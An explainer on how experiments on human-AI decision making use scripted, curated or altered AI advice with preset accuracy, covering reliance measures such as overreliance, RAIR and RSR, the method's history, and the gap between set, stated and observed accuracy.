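# Simulated AI advisors with preset accuracy in experiments on human-AI decision making

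## Scripted AI advice and how reliance is measured

Experiments on human-AI decision making study whether people follow advice from a computer system, when they override it, and whether they decide better with it than alone. In many of these experiments, the researchers write the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI, choose beforehand which ones will be right, and tell participants that an AI produced them. These recommendations are called scripted advice, simulated AI or synthetic AI. The set accuracy is the share of recommendations that the researchers choose to make right.

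In a hypothetical study about loans, a participant reads the profile of a past borrower and judges whether that person repaid. She correctly answers "repaid". The screen then shows that the AI predicts a default, and she changes her answer to "default". The researchers scripted this prediction weeks earlier, without running a model on the profile, by filling in a table that marks the advice about each borrower as right or wrong. They marked the advice about this borrower as wrong, so the software shows every participant the opposite of what happened. The advice is right for seven of the ten borrowers in the table, which gives it a preset accuracy of 70%.

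### The judge-advisor task

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor task. The judge is the person who makes the final decision, and the advisor is the source of the recommendation. The framework comes from research on advice between people. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in 1995.

The procedure has two forms. In the two-stage form, which the loan study uses, the participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. In the one-stage form, the advice appears with the question and the participant answers once. Both are common. Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024), in the *Supplementary Material* to their taxonomy of reliance experiments, count 26 studies that gave the advice before participants had committed to an answer and 29 that gave it afterwards. The two-stage form is much more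 common among studies that test whether people rely on correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a two-stage procedure in 20 of 22 such studies and a one-stage procedure in four, as a few used both.

### Four measures from ten trials

Here is the invented participant's full record. Each question has only two possible answers, so the first answer and the advice match whenever both are right or both are wrong.

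| Trial | First answer | Advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | right | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong |

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduces two further measures, both calculated only from trials on which the advice differs from the person's first answer. Of the trials with a wrong first answer and right advice, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share on which the person switches to the right answer. Of the trials with a right first answer and wrong advice, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the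 share on which the person keeps the right answer. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

| Measure | Trials that qualify | Trials that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | advice wrong: 3, 6, 9 | followed it: 3, 9 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Underreliance | advice right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | rejected it: 5, 10 | 2/7 = 29% |
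| RAIR | first answer wrong, advice right: 2, 5, 7, 10 | switched: 2, 7 | 2/4 = 50% |
| RSR | first answer right, advice wrong: 3, 6 | kept the answer: 6 | 1/2 = 50% |

These percentages depend on which trials are counted in the denominator, and researchers disagree about that. Trial 9 is the main problem case. The participant was wrong before she saw any advice, the advice repeated her mistake, and she kept her answer. Under the plain definition, she overrelied because she followed wrong advice, and the overreliance rate is 67%. Eckhardt and colleagues also describe a narrower usage, taken from the literature on advice between people, in which a person overrelies only by changing a right answer to a wrong one. This usage excludes trial 9, so the rate becomes one trial in two, or 50%, which equals 100% minus the RSR. The formula in Raees and Papangelis divides by all six disagreement trials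 in the table, which gives one in six, or 17%.

Studies measure reliance in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten followed the plain definition and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Thirteen studies reported a measure labelled overreliance.

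When the answer is a number, such as a rent or a sales forecast, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who guesses a rent of 1,000, hears 1,400 and settles on 1,100 has a weight of advice of 100/400, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure shows how far people move toward the advice, but not whether they should have.

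### What the first answer is for

Strike out the first-answer column, which is what a one-stage study does, and overreliance and underreliance on the plain definition survive. They need only the advice and the final answer. RAIR and RSR do not survive. Seven trials carry right advice and five of those end in a right answer, but nobody can tell how many of the five the participant would have got right unaided. If she would have got all of them, the advice corrected nothing and her RAIR is 0 out of 2. If she would have got none, it is 5 out of 7, or 71%. Her RSR could by the same reasoning lie anywhere from 33% to 100%. (Both ranges assume that she never abandons an answer the advice has just confirmed.)

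Schemmer and colleagues argue that the main defect of the older measures is that a person who "relies" on correct advice may already have known the answer. They therefore exclude every trial on which the advice confirms the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the definition of reliance, which is the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. For the invented participant, that is three trials in six.

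A two-stage study makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which many real decisions do not. Work on face matching suggests that separating a person's own attempt from the advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The two-stage design may therefore change how much people rely on advice, even if it measures that reliance precisely.

RAIR and RSR are most useful as a pair, because a change that only makes people more compliant raises RAIR and lowers RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples followed the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their RAIR was higher than that of participants who saw only which features had driven the prediction, and their RSR was lower than that of participants who got no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found a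 more encouraging pattern when they highlighted the words that had influenced a classifier of hotel reviews. RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR stayed near 70%.

Guo and colleagues object to the usual terms for a different reason, which the ten trials illustrate. The participant got six answers right but would have got seven by accepting every recommendation, so judged by her score, she followed the advice too little. Yet her overreliance is 67% and her underreliance 29%, which suggests that she followed it too much. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published experiments, where teams of a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone, even though most of the damage seems to come from accepting bad advice.

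Their remedy is to compare the participant with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever answer, the participant's or the AI's, has the better expected payoff. If the loan profiles contained enough information to tell good advice from bad every time, which real material rarely does, the ideal decision-maker would get nine right, missing only trial 9, where both answers are wrong. If the ideal decision-maker had to side with the AI on exactly three of the six disagreements, as the participant did, the best possible score would be eight. The participant got six right, three fewer than the ideal. She lost one of those three answers by following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and two by following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. An experimenter would treat the two faults differently, because telling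 people how accurate the AI is might repair the reliance loss but do little for the discrimination loss.

### Who or what writes the advice

These measures require only a recommendation, a correct answer and a participant. The recommendation can come from several sources, not just a real AI.

Scripted advice can be delivered by a hidden person. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants judged moral dilemmas alongside what they believed was an autonomous system. A confederate of the researchers operated the interface, triggering prerecorded messages in a synthetic robotic voice. The confederate followed a predetermined sequence and did not choose the content. An operator who improvises replies can respond to anything a participant does, but nobody knows how accurate the advice was until the session is over.

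More often, the advice comes from a file prepared in advance. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which the simulated AI suggested the best target on five of eight trials, a second-rate target on two and the worst target on one, with the order varied across participants. The reported accuracy is 0.75 because each second-rate suggestion earned half a point, but the advice was fully right on only 62.5% of trials. The meaning of a preset accuracy therefore depends on how the researchers scored the advice.

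In some scripts, the advice depends on the participant's own answer. The experiment described in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) gave people up to two seconds to say whether a face was a photograph or computer-generated, and then showed them the "AI" classification. The software matched the participant's answer on a random 75% of trials and contradicted it on the rest. This fixes the rate of agreement, but the accuracy of the advice rises with the participant's accuracy. Someone who judges 60% of the faces correctly receives advice that is right about 55% of the time (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40), while someone who judges 90% correctly receives advice that is right about 70% of the time. This is harmless when studying how disagreement affects ratings of reliability, but it complicates studying whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

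Researchers can also start from a trained model and alter its output, by flipping some of its answers or replacing the confidence it reports.

Researchers can also leave every output unchanged and choose which ones to show. The hotel-review experiment used this approach, called curated advice. Schemmer and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished deceptive reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy. It would have misclassified about two of 16 randomly chosen reviews. RSR counts only the mistakes on questions a person first got right, so many participants would have had one usable trial or none. The researchers therefore picked four reviews from each combination of true class and correct or incorrect prediction. Participants saw real model outputs, half of them wrong, and received no specific information about the model's performance.

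The last kind of advisor is a live model, either a classifier or a language model. Participants see its outputs without selection or editing, so the advice is as accurate as the model is on the study's questions.

Scripted advice covers prewritten files, rules that react to participants, operators who play predetermined messages, and altered model output. In each case, the researchers decided what the advice would be. Curated advice is not scripted, because a model actually made each recommendation, including the mistakes. Its accuracy is still as artificial as a script's. The classifier that was right 86% of the time in testing was right only about half the time for the people who used it. With either kind of advice, the experimenter chooses how accurate the AI is alone, which affects any judgment of whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Schemmer and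 colleagues define appropriate reliance by that comparison, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues also uses it.

### How common the practice is

Three reviews give counts, and each drew its boundary differently.

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 papers that used no actual model. Its papers came from a search of the main conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing from 2018 to 2021, with more added through citations. The total is more than 100 papers according to the abstract, but more than 80 within scope according to the method section, so the 11 are roughly 10 to 14 per cent.

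Schaschek and colleagues put 9 of 55 experiments (16%) in this class, including the 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before accepting advice. They classed the other 46 as "fully functional AI". That group includes the hotel-review experiment with its hand-picked 50% accuracy, so researchers, rather than a model, set the accuracy participants saw in more than 16% of the experiments.

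In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis reported the most recent and highest share of studies that simulated the AI, 7 of 22 (32%). The other 15 used an actual AI. The review included only peer-reviewed experiments published from 2018 onwards that objectively measured overreliance, underreliance or appropriate reliance. Most of the 22 appeared between 2023 and 2025.

Somewhere between a tenth and a third of experiments in this field seem to have had no working AI, and an unknown number of others used curated outputs. The figures of 11 papers, 16% and 32% are not evidence of a rising trend, because the samples are small and overlap, and the last one selects for studies that need a good supply of wrong advice, which is easy to script. Eckhardt and colleagues classify the literature by whether advice came from a hidden human source, manually selected outputs or a live system, and a count of studies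 in those categories would give a better estimate than the two-way splits do. The field they surveyed is young. Their search, which ran to the end of 2023, found 71 articles, one from 2018 and 31 from 2023.

### Where the practice came from

Reviews often classify studies with scripted AI advice as "Wizard of Oz" studies, a software design term for studies in which a person or a script secretly stands in for a machine. In the 1960s the design researcher Nigel Cross tested "computer-aided design" systems that were really human operators answering through a remote console. John F. Kelley named the method around 1980, during his doctoral work at Johns Hopkins University on a calendar program meant to understand typed English. Kelley first played the computer himself, out of the participants' sight, and then gradually replaced his own interventions with code. The simulation was a way to develop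 a product, and how often it made mistakes was of no particular interest.

The interest in error rates came from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. Engineers wanted to know how operators behave when a usually dependable machine fails, but real machines fail too seldom and too unpredictably to study, so researchers programmed the failures. In a well-known 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people share a simulated flight task with an automatic monitor that was set to catch 87.5% of malfunctions for one group and 56.25% for another. Much of the vocabulary also dates from this period. In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, which Eckhardt and colleagues equate with overreliance and underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the measurement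 of reliance back through this work to John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 studies, and dates the surge of experiments with AI advisors to around 2020. Most of those experiments used systems that output a single label, such as "repaid" or "default", which researchers can easily script without running a model.

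## What fixing the advice lets an experimenter control

Scripting advice takes few resources, but researchers who defend it mostly cite the control it gives them. Lai and colleagues give both reasons in their survey. How much people rely on advice depends on how often it is wrong and on which questions. With a real model, both depend on the model's training and the questions, so researchers can't easily change one without changing the other. To study the effect of either, a researcher must therefore decide, question by question, where the advice will be wrong.

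The first two steps are fairly sound. The third is also true, but it supports less than it seems to, because a researcher can decide where the advice is wrong and still use a real model for much of the work.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied whether an interface can make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They did not train a model because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error the AI would make".

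Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, then its replacement from another list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

The simulated AI identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it recommended replacing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrates. The researchers had designed each meal so that one ingredient had far more carbohydrates than the others. The wrong advice therefore always targeted a low-carbohydrate food, and a participant who looked at the plate had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Only the recognition step was simulated. An actual algorithm chose the suggested replacements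 from a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients, ranking them by how many molecules they shared with the original and how much carbohydrate they saved.

Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks of 13, with a different interface in each block. One question per block was for practice, and six of the remaining 24 carried wrong advice. One condition had no AI. Two interfaces showed the advice and an explanation straight away, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three more were "cognitive forcing functions", meaning designs that interrupt quick acceptance. Depending on the interface, people had to click to see the advice, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 199 of them.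 Most of those excluded had repeatedly removed ingredients that were not on the plate.

These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw it with its explanation got 8% of the meals right, compared with 49% for people without an AI. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. It reduced overreliance on the first choice, but the drop from 30% to 26% for the complete swap was not significant. Overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, while the fall from 50% to 37% among everyone else was not significant. People handled wrong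 advice best with the interfaces they trusted and liked least.

Over all the questions, cognitive forcing made no difference (57% against 56%), and the set accuracy largely explains why. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages in the table imply that people were right on about 72% of the correctly advised meals with plain explanations, and on about 67% with cognitive forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice and lost about five on the rest, which nearly cancels out. With the same behaviour, forcing would have been about seven points ahead at 50% accuracy and about three points behind at 90%, with the break-even point near 80%. This assumes that people would treat a better or worse AI in the same way, which they might not. Even so, the finding of no overall benefit applies to an AI that is right 75% of the time.

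### Testing the first two steps

The advisor's error rate changes how participants behave, as well as the overall results, when they can find out about it. In image-classification experiments from 2022, described below, participants learned the correct answer after every trial, and they accepted advice more often from the more accurate classifiers. Without feedback or a stated accuracy, participants must judge the advice mostly by whether each recommendation looks right, so a researcher may see little difference between 60% and 90% accuracy in how willing they are to follow any given piece of advice.

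When experimenters use a real model, its accuracy can change with the task, as it did in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants got AI predictions on questions from census data and questions about students. The AI was less accurate on the student questions, and participants followed it less often there (p = 0.01) and scored lower. They may have followed it less because they sensed that it was worse, or because they felt they knew more about students. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the error rate and the questions changed together. Scripted advice could have had the same error rate on both sets.

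A real model also tends to make errors on the items that people find difficult. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), the classifier had low accuracy on the images participants felt least confident about.

In a hypothetical experiment, half the questions are easy and half are hard. A model answers 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones correctly, or 80% overall. People working alone answer 90% and 50% correctly. Seven in eight of the model's errors fall on hard questions, so unaided people would get about 74% of the questions that the model gets right, but only 55% of those that it gets wrong. A researcher who compares trials with correct advice to trials with incorrect advice would therefore find a gap of about 19 points in people's accuracy even if the advice had no effect.

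### Right and wrong advice on the same question

Randomising correctness within each question removes that gap. The researcher prepares a right and a wrong recommendation for every question and randomly chooses which each participant sees. Hard questions are then no more likely than easy ones to come with wrong advice. In the invented example, people would score 70% unaided both on trials with right advice and on trials with wrong advice, so any remaining difference comes from the advice. The researcher can also compare people who got right advice on a question with people who got wrong advice on the same question.

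*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. For each of 12 two-option factual questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right option was correct, and then why the wrong one was. Each of the 308 participants saw eight of these answers, four right and four wrong, attributed to a fictional language model called Theta.

When Theta's answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and only 67% of the right ones. The choice of questions helps explain this surprising result. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right, so most participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they saw Theta's. Randomising makes the comparison between right and wrong advice fair for a given set of questions, but the result may not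 hold for a different set.

Fixing the advice also leaves some differences that nobody planned. The researchers assigned correctness at random, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the explanations for right answers did, which gave people a second cue. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong advice 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

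Buçinca and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They seem to have given wrong advice on the same meals to everyone who had the AI, and they compared this group with people who judged the meals without it. The unaided group did slightly better on the meals chosen for wrong advice (49%) than on all the meals together (42%), so those meals were not unusually hard. A trained image recogniser, by contrast, would probably have missed ingredients that people also find hard to make out.

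### Twenty questions at 80% accuracy

Fixing the advice lets an experimenter control how many errors each participant sees. If instead a participant gets 20 recommendations, each independently right with probability 0.8, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 × 0.2 = 4 and a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8. Only 22% of participants would see exactly four errors. About 7% would see one or none, and about 9% would see seven or more.

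When the AI's advice is scripted, every participant sees the same number of errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged 20 tutor responses in each condition with an AI whose accuracy the researchers had set at 0.8, and everyone saw three false negatives and one false positive. Vasconcelos et al. (2022) likewise made exactly six of 30 predictions wrong in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

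Overreliance is the share of wrong-advice trials in which a person follows the advice, so the number of errors affects how precisely it can be estimated. If a person's true rate is 50%, an estimate from *k* wrong-advice trials has a standard error of √(0.25/*k*), which is 25 percentage points with four errors and 50 with one. If the advisor makes no errors, overreliance can't be estimated.

How much precision a study loses when the number of advisor errors varies depends on its analysis. If the researcher calculates a rate for each participant and then averages the rates, the part of the variance that comes from having few trials per person is about 27% higher than if every participant saw four errors. That part rises about as much as it would if the study lost a fifth of its sample. Pooling the trials avoids most of this loss, because a hundred participants would produce 400 wrong-advice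 trials, give or take 18, and variation that small hardly affects a group average.

Fixing the number of errors therefore helps most when a study compares individuals, for example to test whether people who enjoy effortful thinking overrely less. It also helps when participants get feedback. Otherwise, one participant could see one error in 20 and another could see seven, which means their AIs were right 95% and 65% of the time although both participants were meant to be in the same condition.

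Even with exactly four errors, a person's measured overreliance can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Setting the accuracy at 50% yields ten errors and cuts the standard error to 16 points, but few people would want to use an AI that inaccurate.

The example also overstates the drawback of using a real model. The number of errors varies from participant to participant only if each one gets a new random set of questions, or if a live language model answers anew each time. If everyone gets the same 20 questions, an ordinary classifier makes the same mistakes for all of them. The researcher can count those mistakes before recruiting anybody and, if there aren't four, swap questions until there are.

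### How much control a real model allows

Swapping questions is one of several ways to get control without inventing an AI, and their existence is the main objection to the third step. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, argues that the technical excuse for synthetic AI has weakened, because language models now provide a working AI for almost any task. He grants that using them costs control. The cost differs a good deal from one method to another:

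| Method | Exact number of errors | Same question right for some people and wrong for others | Errors a model really made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice written from scratch | yes | yes | no |
| Curated outputs of one model | yes | no | yes |
| Flipped outputs | yes | yes | only those left unflipped |
| One classifier trained to several levels | only if the questions are curated too | where the versions disagree | yes |
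| Language model told which answer to defend | yes | yes | no, though the wording is its own |

Curated advice is the least intrusive of these. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used two models, which were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time in testing. Either would have made three or four mistakes in 16 typical cases. The researchers picked ten right predictions and six wrong ones for each participant, so the advice was 62.5% accurate. They decided against training a worse model because its errors and explanations would not have been realistic for a system that anyone would accept.

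Researchers have also selected cases for other reasons. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), three of the nine patient cases that each clinician saw came from a subset with potentially harmful predictions, because a random sample might have contained too few such cases to analyse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, which left more room for a person and the AI together to outperform either alone.

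*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes an experiment that controlled only the AI's overall accuracy. The task used several sets of CAPTCHA images, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers changed how many images came from each set until the AI's overall accuracy was 50%. Its accuracy within each set stayed the same, so participants could still learn which images the model really handled badly.

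If a single model always gives the same answer to a question, curation cannot pair that question with right advice for one person and wrong advice for another. The wrong-advice questions are still the ones that are hard for the model, and selecting questions would leave the hypothetical 19-point gap unchanged.

Comparing different models adds a further problem. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten visual puzzles, chosen so that each condition had six right predictions and four wrong ones. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the advice in one condition and DCNet in two others. Because models fail on different puzzles, keeping the accuracy equal may well have meant using different puzzles. Participants who saw the AI's probabilities for each option recovered from 37.5% of its errors, against 16.2% for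 those who read the language model's explanations. With 20 people per condition, that is about 30 recoveries against 13. The differences between conditions were not quite significant (p = 0.055), and even if they had been, the puzzles might have caused them as much as the interface did.

Flipping some of a model's outputs solves the problem of difficulty, because the researcher can flip the answer to any question for a random half of the participants. Collins recounts that Rastogi and colleagues flipped some predictions in a 2022 study of anchoring. The method's weakness is that flipping an answer doesn't change the confidence score or explanation that goes with it. If a model gives a 95% chance that a borrower will repay and the researcher changes the label to "default", the 95% now supports the wrong answer, while any explanation still supports repayment. The researcher has to rewrite these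 or leave them out, and a rewritten explanation is scripted advice, even though it started from a real model's output.

Changing only how a model reports its judgement is safer. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), three groups of 100 people saw output from the same overly cautious AI. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and the third saw only yes-or-no classifications. Because the model was the same, differences between the groups come from the form of the advice.

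### One classifier at three levels of accuracy

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, deliberately trained worse models, an approach the curators had rejected. They fine-tuned VGG-19, an image-recognition network, on photographs of everyday things such as chairs, dogs and boats, distorted with eight levels of noise. They trained classifier A for a tenth of one pass through the training images, B for one full pass and C for ten. A pilot study with 145 people had measured human accuracy on such images. On average, A was less accurate than people, B about as accurate and C more accurate.

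Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. The AI's advice appeared as a grid of the same categories, shaded darker where the classifier gave a higher probability. Each person worked with one classifier, was not told how accurate it was, and saw the correct answer after every image. In one experiment, 60 people saw the advice together with the image on three quarters of the trials. In the other, 75 people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer.

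Advice from all three classifiers, even A, improved people's accuracy. When the advice came with the image, people reached 57% with A, 62% with B and 68% with C. When they gave their own answer first, they reached 56%, 61% and 65%. They accepted advice more often when they were unsure and the classifier was confident, and more often from better classifiers. They were also good at choosing when to accept it. The average participant's pattern of reliance was better than 97% of the possible patterns with A, 87% with B and 92% with C. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 132 people and three classifiers trained in the same way. They suggest that people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, and that feedback taught them what the AI could do.

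So accuracy can vary without scripted advice, and every error is one that a classifier really made. But Tejeda and colleagues could not set an exact accuracy or choose which images each classifier would get wrong. Extra training may also change how confident a classifier is and which images it still misses, so A and C may differ in more than accuracy.

The finding that people accept more advice from better classifiers could hold even if nobody had formed any opinion of the classifiers. When a more accurate classifier disagrees with someone, it is more likely to be right, and the person may see this by looking again. To separate the effect of reputation from that of the quality of each recommendation, an experimenter needs to give identical advice on identical questions to people who have had different experiences with an AI. This is easy with scripted advice. An experimenter with real classifiers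 could come close by ending the session with images on which A and C give the same answer.

### Assigning the answer and leaving the words to a model

Language models allow another compromise. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants a live chat assistant running on GPT-4o alongside seven reasoning problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short rationale. Participants could ask it anything about the problem or ignore it.

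In the first study, 121 people worked without the assistant and got 45.8% right. The 238 people who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When it was wrong, those who consulted it followed its answer about 80% of the time. Because the problems it got wrong were chosen at random, their difficulty cannot explain the gap between 71.0% and 31.5%. Shaw and Nave had the same control over this as they would have had with a script, and participants still had a real conversation. They did not control the exact wording of the advice or who saw it. People consulted the assistant on only a little over half of the trials, so the 80% describes only those who chose to ask. The assistant's errors were also ones the researchers had told GPT-4o to make, rather than its own.

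Controlling how the advice is delivered is even easier. In the first study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could query a language model live. In the next study, anyone who asked for advice instead saw one of three answers the model had given to that question in the first study. This eliminated failed queries and waiting times while keeping the answers genuine.

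Buçinca and colleagues could probably run their experiment this way today by showing a language model the photograph and telling it to overlook the rice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, gives a stronger reason to write the advice from scratch. The researchers wanted recommendations with a bias of known size and direction. They could not run explanation techniques on COMPAS, an existing prediction system, and they could not guarantee that a model of their own would have no unnoticed biases. Flipping or curating such a model's outputs would have left any unnoticed biases in the rest. So they simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, and accepted that the findings may not carry over to real systems, particularly to how persuasive those systems are.

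## Accuracy: the rate that is set, stated and shown

One experiment can have three different accuracies: the set accuracy, which is the share of correct advice in the researchers' script; the stated accuracy, which participants are told; and the observed accuracy, which they could work out from feedback. Participants never see the script, and many studies give them neither a stated accuracy nor feedback. If researchers report that people overrelied on an AI with 75% accuracy, it matters which accuracy was 75% and whether participants could have known it.

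### Three figures that need unpacking

Even the set accuracy can depend on how suggestions are scored. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, 32 people wearing headsets had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines in a two-floor building would get them a coffee soonest, including the walk and the queue. Each set of four had one best machine, two second-rate ones and one worst. The AI's accuracy of 0.75 includes half credit for second-rate suggestions, and only five of its eight suggestions were the best machine. Random choices would average 0.5 on that scale, or 0.25 if only the best machine counted.

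The researchers used both scales. They gave participants half credit for choosing a second-rate machine, but counted accepting a second-rate suggestion as overreliance and paid a bonus only for the best machine. Someone who took every suggestion would have scored 0.75 while overrelying on three trials out of eight. Participants heard no accuracy figure and, with no feedback after the practice trials, had little chance to observe the AI's accuracy. The researchers withheld this information to keep trust in the AI from affecting their comparison of two ways to display the building.

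In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, but its advice was right in 58.3% of the 36 trials that followed practice. They wanted to know whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's answer. The 47 participants used advice from a simple statistical model to predict whether students would pass a class. The model was right on 70.8% of its training data and 66.5% of its test data. Participants first did 15 practice trials with feedback, which the researchers had picked to match the stated accuracy (the closest possible is 13 right out of 15, or 87%).

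The researchers deliberately lowered the AI's accuracy by showing participants the opposite of the model's prediction for eight students it had classified correctly. This reduced the number of correct predictions from 29 of 36 (81%) to 21. Disagreement with the flipped advice rose from 48% when people had 10 seconds to 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 trials, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, although a quarter of that advice was wrong too. Even if all those disagreements were with wrong advice, participants must have followed about 60% of the wrong advice on those trials.

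Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap as realistic, since a model often does worse in use than in testing. Collins objects that nobody can study anchoring bias after deliberately giving people good reason to trust the AI. He seems right to object to the word "bias", because someone who has been told the AI is 85% accurate, and has just watched it get 13 out of 15 right, is being sensible when she defers to it in a hurry. The objection doesn't apply to the effect of time, because everyone heard the same figure and the researchers randomised the order of the time limits. But the 52% who accepted flipped advice at 10 seconds are a poor guide to how people would treat an AI they knew was right 58% of the time.

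A third kind of script has no set accuracy until the participant answers. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults six questions about which of two countries had the larger population. The AI always recommended the country the participant had not picked. It was therefore wrong on the 1,777 trials where the participant's first answer was right and right on the other 995, an overall accuracy of 36%. For a participant who answered all six questions correctly, the AI was always wrong, while for one who answered only two correctly, it was right two thirds of the time. The face-judgement experiment used the opposite rule, with software that usually agreed with participants and so gave better advice to better judges.

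Mizrak and colleagues found that people took more advice from an AI that sounded understanding. When the advice was wrong, 24.2% switched to it after a neutral message and 32.3% after a warm one. When it was right, 26.3% and 39.4% did. If both groups started with 64% of their answers right, both ended at about 58%, so the extra switching made little difference to final accuracy. Mizrak and colleagues note that this design can show that warmth increases both kinds of switching, but not whether it makes people more or less sensitive to the AI's accuracy, because that accuracy depended entirely on what each participant already knew.

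### Stating one accuracy and showing another

Researchers have to vary one kind of accuracy while holding the others constant to find out which one people respond to. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) did this in three large experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants read about a speed date, predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. They went through these steps for 40 dates, and after the first 20 a single screen showed them how often they and the model had been right.

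In the first experiment, 1,994 people were told either nothing about the model's accuracy or that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set. Everyone saw the same 40 dates and the same predictions, 80% of which were right in the first half. The stated figures were still true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies when each was tested on 500 people outside its training data. They then chose dates on which all four models made the same predictions. This neatly separates stated accuracy from set accuracy without lying to participants, though they may well have taken the figure as a forecast of the model's accuracy on the dates they saw.

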